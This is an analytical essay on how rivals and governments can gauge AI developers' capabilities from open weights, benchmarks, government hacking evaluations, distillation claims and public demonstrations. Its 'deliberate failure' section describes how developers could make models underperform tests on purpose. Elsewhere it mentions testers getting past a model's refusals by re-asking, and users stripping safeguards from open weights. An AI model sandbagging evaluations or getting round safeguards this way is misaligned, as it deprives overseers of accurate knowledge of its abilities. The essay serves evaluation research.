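An open-weight release sets a lower bound on its developer's capability. OpenAI and Google both publish the weights of some models but keep their most capable ones on their own servers (Krywko 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). A rival that judged either company by its open models would underestimate it.

The bound should be tighter for Moonshot AI, which called Kimi K3 its most capable model to date when announcing it in July 2026. But outsiders have to take a company's word that it has nothing better in-house, and companies do use models before releasing them. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on speeding up the code that runs on AI chips.

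Further training can also improve a model after its release. In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were out. In *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark drawn from Japanese financial certification exams, K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than K3 with the same number of parameters. Anyone with the K3 weights and enough chips could have tried to improve it too. The wording of instructions also affects performance. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplies.

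Model weights contain no record of what training cost, which chips were used or where the data came from. *Kimi K3*, the model card Moonshot AI published with the model's weights, names the chips on which the company ran some of its tests, but not those on which it trained the model. Weights also do not show how many customers a developer can serve. Krywko reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

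Governments without enough hardware can't run the test and have to trust someone else's results. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, and it needs many expensive chips to run at a useful speed. Download counts are a poor substitute for testing. According to NIST, Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, improved on the best open-weight models before it, but a month after its release it had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age.

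### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, under a licence that let anyone copy and reuse it. R1 had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion at each step. It showed users the reasoning behind its answers, which was unusual then. On the scores published at its release, R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1-preview.

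The stock market took several days to react. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, dates the main fall to 24–27 January, after outside analyses and figures on R1's popularity had begun to circulate. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 17% of its value. Taboga interprets the fall as a reaction to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained the model very cheaply, which suggested that the industry would need fewer chips.

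Outsiders could test R1's ability, but they couldn't tell from its weights whether the training had been cheap. They could partly check the low price, since any company could rent chips, host R1 and see what it cost to run. Taboga treats the fall in share prices as a pattern rather than a measured effect of the release, because companies were reporting earnings during the same days. The fear about chip sales proved wrong, as Nvidia's revenue for the three months to April rose from $44 billion in 2025 to $82 billion in 2026.

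Writing in October 2026, Taboga still places R1 close to the frontier at the time of its release. In September 2025 NIST announced that government testing by CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The two findings are compatible, because American companies had released stronger models in the eight months between R1's release and the announcement. CAISI's finding on cost is also compatible with DeepSeek's low prices, since a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use if it needs more of them or fails more often.

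### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, K3 was available only as a service. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted on launch day that developers could not yet inspect the model or run it themselves.

Testers could still send questions to Kimi K3, and several ranked it highly. The testing firm Vals AI placed it second, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed the two strongest American models then available, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

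The promise to publish made these early results more credible. If Moonshot had secretly answered the testers with a better model, it would have had to publish a weaker one within eleven days, and the testers could have compared the two. But Moonshot could have missed the deadline and blamed technical problems, so the promise was weaker evidence than the weights.

Investors did not wait for the weights. Taboga compares the two market reactions:

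| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Weights available | 20 January 2025 | 27 July 2026 |
| Main market reaction | 24–27 January | 15–17 July |
| Price per million output tokens | $2.19 | $15 |
| Price of a leading American rival | $60 (o1-preview) | $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Change in Nvidia's share price | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Change in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies | −1.5% | −1.5% |

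The largest falls in July were among Moonshot's Chinese competitors. Z.ai, listed under its older name Zhipu AI, lost 35%, and MiniMax lost 17%. Taboga argues that because K3 came with no claim of cheap training, investors treated it as a new competitor for companies that sell similar models and little else. This explanation is harder to establish than in R1's case, because chip stocks were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again.

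As promised, Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Outsiders could then test K3 without Moonshot's cooperation or knowledge, and Moonshot could no longer withdraw the model or change it for people who had a copy. Moonshot also lost control over the model's safeguards, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, as CAISI had noted in its report on GLM-5.2.

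The day after the release, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) described an argument in Silicon Valley over whether the United States should ban Chinese open models. A ban could keep American companies from using K3, but it would not remove the copies that people elsewhere had already downloaded.

### The British and American test of K3

The two governments published their main test of K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. It covers only hacking. The first part used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real security flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model tries to build an attack and scores higher the closer it comes to taking over the target. In the second part, models tried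 to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited at the highest level, out of 41 | 0 | not stated | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). At the benchmark's highest level, the attacker can run any program on the target.

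These results show why it matters that outsiders can choose the tests. Moonshot's model card lists more than 40 benchmarks, and K3 comes close to Claude Fable 5 or beats it on many of them. None of the listed benchmarks is devoted to hacking, though one of Moonshot's own coding tests includes some security tasks.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they ran only some of their tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The estimates for other models draw on more tasks in more areas, so K3's has a wider margin of error. The page, updated on 12 August, still describes the release of the weights as a future event.

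K3's successes in these tests are stronger evidence than its failures. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it can succeed at least occasionally, although the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in. The two best American models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's success rate closely, since a model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time.

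The result of zero out of 41 also doesn't rule out some ability at the highest level. If K3 could reach that level on 7% of such tasks, it would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty. Under either calculation, K3 remains far behind the American models. But both results are for K3 as Moonshot hosted it in July, and anyone can now train the published weights specifically for hacking.

### The distillation allegations

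American companies and agencies say that Chinese developers built their models partly by copying American ones. According to Taboga, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax in February 2026 of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they focused on coding, software tool use and long multi-step tasks. Moonshot later reported some of K3's best results in the same areas, but has not confirmed or denied training K3 on such data.

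In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They described distillation as the core of these companies' development and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They accused Moonshot of training K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of American models. The next day China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

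The denial is weak evidence, because Beijing would have issued it whether or not the charge was true. American officials also have a motive for making the charge, since it lets them attribute Chinese progress to American models. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us."

The advisory is more specific than the denial and so easier to check, but some of its details don't fit the timeline. The agencies list the models they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the model underlying R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, and GPT-4o, also on the list, was available in time. The discrepancy doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason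 not to rely on the list for what the original R1 was trained on.

American companies' records of accounts, payments and questions could help settle the matter by showing who asked what and when. An independent auditor could examine these records without publishing them. They would not show whether the answers went into a particular model. Moonshot's training data would, but Moonshot has little reason to share it.

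Published weights also offer a way to check a claim of distillation. The agencies advise American companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, to make the copied data less useful. A company could also leave a trace by giving suspicious accounts five odd errors that it gives nobody else. If an unrelated model would independently make each error one time in a hundred, it would make all five by chance one time in ten billion. Anyone could then look for the errors in the open-weight model and repeat the test. Finding none would prove little, because the developer might have removed the altered answers before training.

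Even firm proof of copying would not show how much of K3's ability came from it. Taboga gives a reason to doubt that copying is enough for long tasks. A model trained to imitate another has seen what the original does when things go well, but not how the original would recover from the imitator's mistakes. An imitator that strays from the original's path at 1% of steps will stray at least once in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. American companies also increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy.

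The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, suggested that distillation may explain K3's poor results on ExploitBench. That fits Taboga's argument, since building an attack takes many steps. But K3 would also have done poorly if Moonshot had done little training on hacking. K3 also did well on some long tasks. Moonshot reports that K3 scored 42 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, while Claude Fable 5 scored 35. Moonshot ran that comparison itself, and notes that Fable 5 went into a fallback mode on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score.

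Bessent's claim that copiers can never get ahead can also be tested, though this is harder than it sounds. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in October that K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. A copier could pass one American model by learning from several, so a clear lead over all American models would be much better evidence of independent ability.

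### Why developers give models away

Commercial reasons are enough on their own to explain the release of K3, although publishing a model that was expensive to build can look like a sacrifice. Chinese leaders present such releases as generosity. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing".

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Krywko that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access to K3 after others begin to host it. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese laboratories can buy, so Moonshot can't serve every customer itself. Companies that host K3 on their own chips reach customers that Moonshot can't. Moonshot was also raising money, which is easier with a widely used model. The Straits Times cited a report that it was seeking $2 billion at a valuation of about $30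 billion, ahead of a possible listing in Hong Kong.

Moonshot also placed conditions on commercial use of K3. TechInformed reports that the licence allows free use inside an organisation, but requires some companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products above a certain number of users or amount of revenue must display its branding.

Commercial motives don't weaken the evidence about K3's ability, since a model performs the same on a private test whether its developer released it for profit or out of goodwill. They may even be a reason to rely on published weights over other publicity. Franzen reported that K3.1 Pro's launch came amid allegations about paid influencers, but paying people to praise a model doesn't raise its score when outsiders test it on their own computers.

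A laboratory's motives affect whether it releases its model's weights. A laboratory that trails the leaders gains customers and attention from a release, while one with the best model can charge high prices for access and has more to lose. In July 2026 the developers of the two strongest models available, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, kept their weights private, so a government that took the lack of a release as a sign of weakness would have underrated both.

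## Benchmark scores

Developers publish benchmark scores for nearly every new model, including those whose weights they keep private. Most of these scores are genuine, since outsiders who can use a model may catch a made-up score. A genuine score can still mislead because it depends on choices that the reader may not see.

### How a score is made

On SWE-bench Verified, a tester gives the model a real software project and a description of a fault. The model edits the code using a scaffold, software that lets it open files, run programs and read the output. The tester then runs checks on the result. CAISI uses 489 such problems from 12 projects.

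The tester also decides when to stop the model. CAISI allows 500,000 "weighted tokens" for each of these problems. Tokens the model writes count in full, new tokens it reads count at 23%, and all tokens it reads, including repeats, count at another 2%. A model that has written 200,000 tokens and read 800,000 new ones, or 8 million including repeats, has used 544,000 weighted tokens. CAISI would already have stopped it, even if it was about to find the fault.

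Such choices can change a score by as much as the difference between two models. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Model Drop*, a newsletter's summary of the launch. CAISI measured 74% for V4 Pro and 81% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same week. A reader who compared DeepSeek's figure for V4 Pro with CAISI's figure for GPT-5.5 would think the two models performed about equally. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that needs no scaffold, DeepSeek and CAISI both reported 90% for V4 Pro.

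Repeated attempts can also raise a score. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, and the tester counts a success when any of five attempts works, the success rate rises to about 83%. A developer can also run a whole test several times and publish the best run. OTIS-AIME 2025, a mathematics test, has only 30 questions. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly has an 18% chance of getting at least 29 right in a single run, but an 87% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs.

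Leaked questions have a similar effect. If a model can solve 40% of a test's questions but memorised a random fifth of the test's answers in training, it will score 52%. The developer may not know about the leak, because its training data may include web pages that discuss the test.

A developer can also make its model look better by choosing which tests to report, without any leak or luck. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an analyst's newsletter article, notes that 24 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported when it announced Kimi K3 covered vision or agent work. A missing score doesn't always mean that the model did badly, though Milgrom's buyer would assume so. Z.ai reported no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, yet CAISI found that the model's hacking ability matched an American model four months older, while its overall ability matched one six months older, so hacking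 was, if anything, a relative strength. Z.ai may have thought that its customers didn't care, or that advertising the skill would bring trouble.

### Three benchmarks that lost their authority

Two disputes in 2025 concerned scores that belonged to a different model from the one that customers received.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That rating ranked second on the site. In its announcement, Meta attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version", which it had tuned for conversation and had not released. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it published a sample of the votes and tightened its own rules. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

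*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and luck had typically moved each rating by 10 points, the highest rating would have been about 20 points too high.

The other dispute was about OpenAI's o3. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, when no other model had passed 2%. A month later Epoch AI, the research organisation that built FrontierMath, disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch measured its score at about 10%.

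Both figures could be accurate. OpenAI got the higher one by letting a pre-release model use a lot of computing on each question, and its December chart also included a lower result close to Epoch's. The released o3 was a different model, tuned for speed and cost, and Epoch tested it on a newer set of problems. Epoch later withheld some problems from OpenAI to compare scores on questions the company had seen with scores on those it hadn't. A rival government that read only the December headline would have overestimated what o3's users could do, but not necessarily what OpenAI could do if it was willing to pay for more computing.

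SWE-bench Verified stayed useful for longer, but in February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create it, said it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores, and many of the checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. If the checks wrongly reject correct code on one problem in ten, a perfect programmer who hasn't seen the solutions scores 90%, and a model that remembers them can score higher. Two months after OpenAI's statement, CAISI still included SWE-bench Verified among the nine benchmarks in its evaluation of V4 Pro.

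### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not drop a test after seeing the result. Two of the nine benchmarks were held out. One is PortBench, the private software-rewriting test that CAISI later gave to GLM-5.2. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that the ARC Prize Foundation has kept from the public, though a few outside organisations may have seen them.

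| Benchmark | Access to the questions | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Restricted | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |

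On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On the benchmarks CAISI chose, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek disclosed some of its bad results. According to *Model Drop*, DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming puzzles. It also reported that V4 Pro scored 57.9% to Gemini's 75.6% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the model as slightly worse than the best closed models on public tests of agent work. On DeepSeek's internal tests, it only approached Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old. DeepSeek's private tests were therefore less favorable to the model than the public ones, as CAISI's were.

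Leaked questions can't explain the whole pattern. V4 Pro did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, though CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks. The public tests on which V4 Pro did well are mostly ones that every leading model nearly completes, so they leave little room for a gap. CAISI found something similar in December 2025, when Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one public mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8%, but scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, a public hacking test. Developers may have concentrated their training on the kinds of question in famous mathematics tests, which raises real ability at those questions more than at anything else.

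### From scores to months

To combine tests of different difficulty, CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has one ability and each task one difficulty, and the chance that the model solves the task is a logistic function of ability minus difficulty. On CAISI's scale, the formula is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. An extra 200 points of ability roughly triples the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), and an extra 400 points multiplies them by ten. CAISI chose the ability and difficulty values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five fields equal weight.

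V4 Pro's ability came out at 800 points, Opus 4.6's at 999 and GPT-5.5's at 1260, each with a margin of error just under 30. The 460 points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 multiply the odds by about 14:

| Chance that V4 Pro solves a task | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

This explains why the two models look similar on easy tests and far apart on hard ones. The rise from 90% to 96% on GPQA-Diamond is only six percentage points, but it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7, because failures fall from 10 in 100 to 4.

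A 200-point difference triples the odds of solving a task, which raises a 50% chance to 75% and a 90% chance to about 96%. Hong, reporting on the evaluation for the South Korean outlet Digital Today, misread this as making a task three times more likely to be solved.

The method also assumes that one number describes a model's ability, so that GPT-5.5's advantage over V4 Pro multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. The results fit that assumption only loosely. V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on a science test, FrontierScience, but 14 to 17 percentage points lower on the hacking, abstract reasoning and private software tests. The estimate that V4 Pro is eight months behind therefore averages fields where it was close to the frontier with fields where it was much further back.

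### Objections to CAISI's figure

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarks that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers American export controls on chips, but it is unclear which way that would bias the result. A wide gap between American and Chinese models suggests that the controls work, while a narrow one would help officials who want stricter controls or more money for American research.

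Fixing the benchmarks in advance stops a tester from choosing them by their results, but not from choosing tests on which it expects a rival to do badly. Four of the nine benchmarks in the V4 Pro evaluation had appeared in CAISI's December evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, the three on which V4 Pro trailed most, had not. CAISI probably added new tests mainly because the older ones had become too easy to separate leading models, not to widen the gap, since Cybench had already shown a large one in hacking. In July, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 and assessed GLM-5.2 without a test of abstract reasoning, so the lags in the two reports are not strictly comparable.

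Outsiders can't repeat the PortBench result because the test is kept secret to prevent developers from training on it. In July CAISI gave margins of error of 5.4 points for V4 Pro's score and 2.6 for GPT-5.5's, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 34-point gap. Those margins don't account for a badly built test, however. A third party that both governments trusted could rerun the test in private.

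CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but had to send its questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. This gave OpenAI and Anthropic, but not DeepSeek, an opportunity to see private questions. CAISI describes PortBench as uncontaminated. In the July tests, it also used versions of the American models that the public can't buy, with some safeguards switched off. These versions suit a comparison of maximum ability, but their scores overstate what ordinary customers get, because the public versions would refuse some of the tasks.

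Every model had the same budgets and scaffold, which is fair in one sense, but a developer may have trained its model to work with a different scaffold, and the same number of tokens costs much more with some models than with others. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the cost of a simulated network attack with a budget of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro. If each V4 Pro attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of the 70 would succeed about half the time.

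These objections weaken the exact figure of eight months much more than the claim that V4 Pro was further behind the frontier than DeepSeek's scores suggested. Software budgets don't easily explain the ARC-AGI-2 result, and DeepSeek itself reported a lag of three to six months in reasoning.

### Other estimates of the gap

Several organisations outside the American government have estimated the gap. UK AISI, which works for an American ally, tested V4 Pro's hacking skills. Artificial Analysis averages results from many tests into an index from 0 to 100. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks the index, matches each open model with the earliest closed model that has the same score. Epoch AI combines benchmarks using a method related to CAISI's. It has compared Chinese models with American ones, and its Edwards and Emberson (2026), *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed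 models by 4 months*, compares open-weight models with closed ones.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | V4 Pro, on Artificial Analysis's index | 2.2 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 Pro, reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro, long simulated attacks | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
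| Epoch AI | Best open against best closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese against American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

The estimated gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 grows as the tasks get longer or harder. Artificial Analysis's index gave V4 Pro 52 points and GPT-5.5 60, but the firm's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported wider gaps on the hardest tests. On research-level physics problems, V4 Pro and the two other leading open models scored 4 to 12%, against 27% for GPT-5.5. In October the firm rebuilt its index so that private questions made up most of it for the first time.

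Converting points to months adds another source of disagreement. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by 8 points on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, yet Epoch's average lag is four months. The frontier advances in jumps, so the estimated lag depends on which frontier model the analyst uses for comparison. Kimi K2.6, an open model released a few days before V4 Pro, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. It was eight months behind if matched to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scored 150, or five months behind if matched to Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 and scored about 153. The uncertainty range for K2.6's score, 148 to 159, also includes GPT-5.5's score.

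The estimated lag between AI models can depend more on the choice of index than on the choice of model. For Kimi K3, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months from Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months from a preliminary score on Epoch's. The paper also distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will need to reach the level the leader is at now. The second is a forecast, and it can be much longer if the leader has just made a large jump. A government deciding how much time it has to patch its banks' software needs the forecast, but most published figures give the first.

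The organisations also disagree about the trend. The Decoder noted that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while Artificial Analysis's showed it roughly constant. Edwards and Emberson's figure of four months was slightly more than the three Epoch found in October 2025. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. These findings cover different skills and different sets of models, so they can all be right.

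Percentages are the least useful way to express the gap. The Next Web (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March 2026, and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3% in October. A percentage difference between two ratings depends on where the scale starts. V4 Pro's 800 points on CAISI's scale are 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI had started its scale 10,000 points higher, the difference would be 4%, but each model would still solve the same tasks as before.

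### Ceilings, floors and deliberate failure

Most benchmarks measure something close to the hardest work a model can do and show little about the easy work it still gets wrong. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering an easy question correctly on each try. If its mistakes are random, it will answer that question correctly five times in a row only about 86% of the time. A high score from one try at each question is therefore weak evidence of reliability.

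A low score is weak evidence about the most a model can do. If a strong model passes a difficult hacking test 80% of the time and a weak one passes 1% of the time, a pass is evidence that the model is strong, with a likelihood ratio of 80. A failure is evidence that it is weak, but with a ratio of only about 5, because strong models sometimes fail through bad luck or poor instructions.

Now suppose that the developer would rather look weak, perhaps to stay below a legal threshold or avoid tighter export controls, and that half of all strong developers fail on purpose. The likelihood ratio of a failure drops to about 1.7, which should barely change anyone's mind. A pass still has a ratio of 40, because a weak developer can't choose to pass.

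A developer can deliberately make its model fail a test by training it to refuse certain tasks or do them badly, or by recommending settings that don't suit those tasks. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can also use a weaker model to answer the tester. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings for V4 Pro and checked for mistakes by reproducing one of the company's own scores. That check can't reveal a deliberate weakness in a field where the developer published no scores.

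Models often fail tests for other reasons, which makes deliberate failures hard to spot. V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, mostly those that involved taking a program apart to see how it works, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again. If they had counted each refusal as a failure, they would have underrated the model. They also thought their setup slightly underestimated the open models because they hadn't tuned it to each one. Testers who have a model's weights can also train it on the tasks it failed. If its score rises sharply after a little training, it probably already had the ability.

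## Live demonstrations and results that anyone can check

A developer can also show its AI at work or publish its output. How much a rival learns from this depends on who controls the conditions. The developer controls everything in an edited video and nearly everything in a staged demonstration. In a public contest, the developer faces an opponent who is trying to win. Anyone can check a published proof without the developer's help.

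### Videos and staged shows

In December 2023 Google released a video called "Hands-on with Gemini" to promote its new Gemini models. A person appeared to talk to Gemini while drawing and moving objects in front of a camera, and Gemini answered aloud almost at once. No such conversation had taken place. A Google spokesperson told Android Authority that the company had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, reported that a Google executive nevertheless called the video "completely real" and said the company had shortened parts of it for brevity.

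Gemini may well have produced every answer in the video, but the editing made its task look harder than it was. In one scene the model seemed to work out from a moving hand that the person was playing rock, paper, scissors. Google had actually given it three pictures together and a hint that it was looking at a game. Gemini's co-lead replied to critics with a second video showing how the model really worked. The Decoder (2023) judged that the underlying abilities existed, but that the model was not analysing live video and speech. About a year later, Google's *Gemini 2.0* announced a live voice and video interface that developers could try. A rival who believed the 2023 video would have thought Google's public products were roughly a year more advanced than they were.

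A live demonstration can't be edited, but the audience may not notice a hidden operator. In October 2024 Tesla showed prototypes of its humanoid robot, Optimus, at an event in Burbank, California, meant to excite investors. Employees remotely controlled some of the robots' functions and oversaw many of their conversations with guests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). Tesla had not advertised this, though at least one robot told a guest that it was "assisted by a human", according to Fortune (2025). Quartz reported that the event had "tricked" some analysts.

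The event was reasonable evidence about the robot's body, which had to stand, move and hold things whoever controlled it. It was almost no evidence about the software, because a company whose robots couldn't act alone could have staged the same show. A week later Tesla released a video of Optimus finding its own way to a charging dock, but viewers again had to trust the company about what was controlling the robot. Cutting the robots' radio link in front of the guests would have been a better test, as jamming is for drones in Ukraine. But it would also have stopped an autonomous robot whose software ran on a distant server, so a failure would have been hard to interpret.

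### Contests

In March 2016 AlphaGo won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles. The two sides had agreed on the rules and time limits beforehand, and the public could follow every move. The result would have been harder to fake with a hidden human operator than a demonstration of a robot serving drinks, because hardly anyone alive could have beaten Lee four times in five games.

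AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee was much better evidence that it belonged among the best players than that it was better than all of them. A program with a 5% chance of winning each game would win 4–1 in about three of every 100,000 matches. A program exactly as good as Lee would do so 16% of the time, and one with a 90% chance of winning each game would do so 33% of the time. The score was therefore only about twice as likely for a program far stronger than Lee as for his equal. A contest needs many games to measure strength much beyond the opponent's.

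Lee's single win also exposed a weakness in AlphaGo, when his 78th move in the fourth game led it into a series of poor replies. An opponent has good reason to look for such weaknesses, which a developer choosing examples for a video has no reason to include.

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems for school students each year, so a model can't have memorised the answers as it can with leaked test questions. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six, and both companies reported scores of 35 out of 42. Only Google had entered the competition, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the Olympiad's coordinators had marked its model's answers by the same criteria they used for students.

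OpenAI ran its model on the same problems and published its score first, on 19 July. OpenAI's researcher Alexander Wei said, in a statement that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced, that the model had worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Three former Olympiad medallists had marked each answer. OpenAI had arranged the marking itself, and its score of 35 points was exactly that year's gold threshold, so a stricter marker who took off one point for a small gap would have reduced the result to silver.

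OpenAI reduced the risk of lenient marking by publishing its solutions, which let any mathematician mark them again. But a marker who sees only finished answers, whether hired by the company or appointed by the Olympiad, can't tell how many drafts the model wrote or who picked the best one.

### Hard to find and easy to check

Some results are hard to find but easy to check, so they need no grader. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But anyone given a list of 300 names can have a computer confirm it in moments by looking up 44,850 pairs, even if they are no good at searching themselves.

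Mathematical proofs are usually easier to check than to find, but checking them by hand can still take years. In 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the original, three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in fewer than 70 pages. One of the books other mathematicians wrote to fill in the details ran to more than 500 pages, according to FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026). A government without expert topologists would have had to rely on other people to judge the proof.

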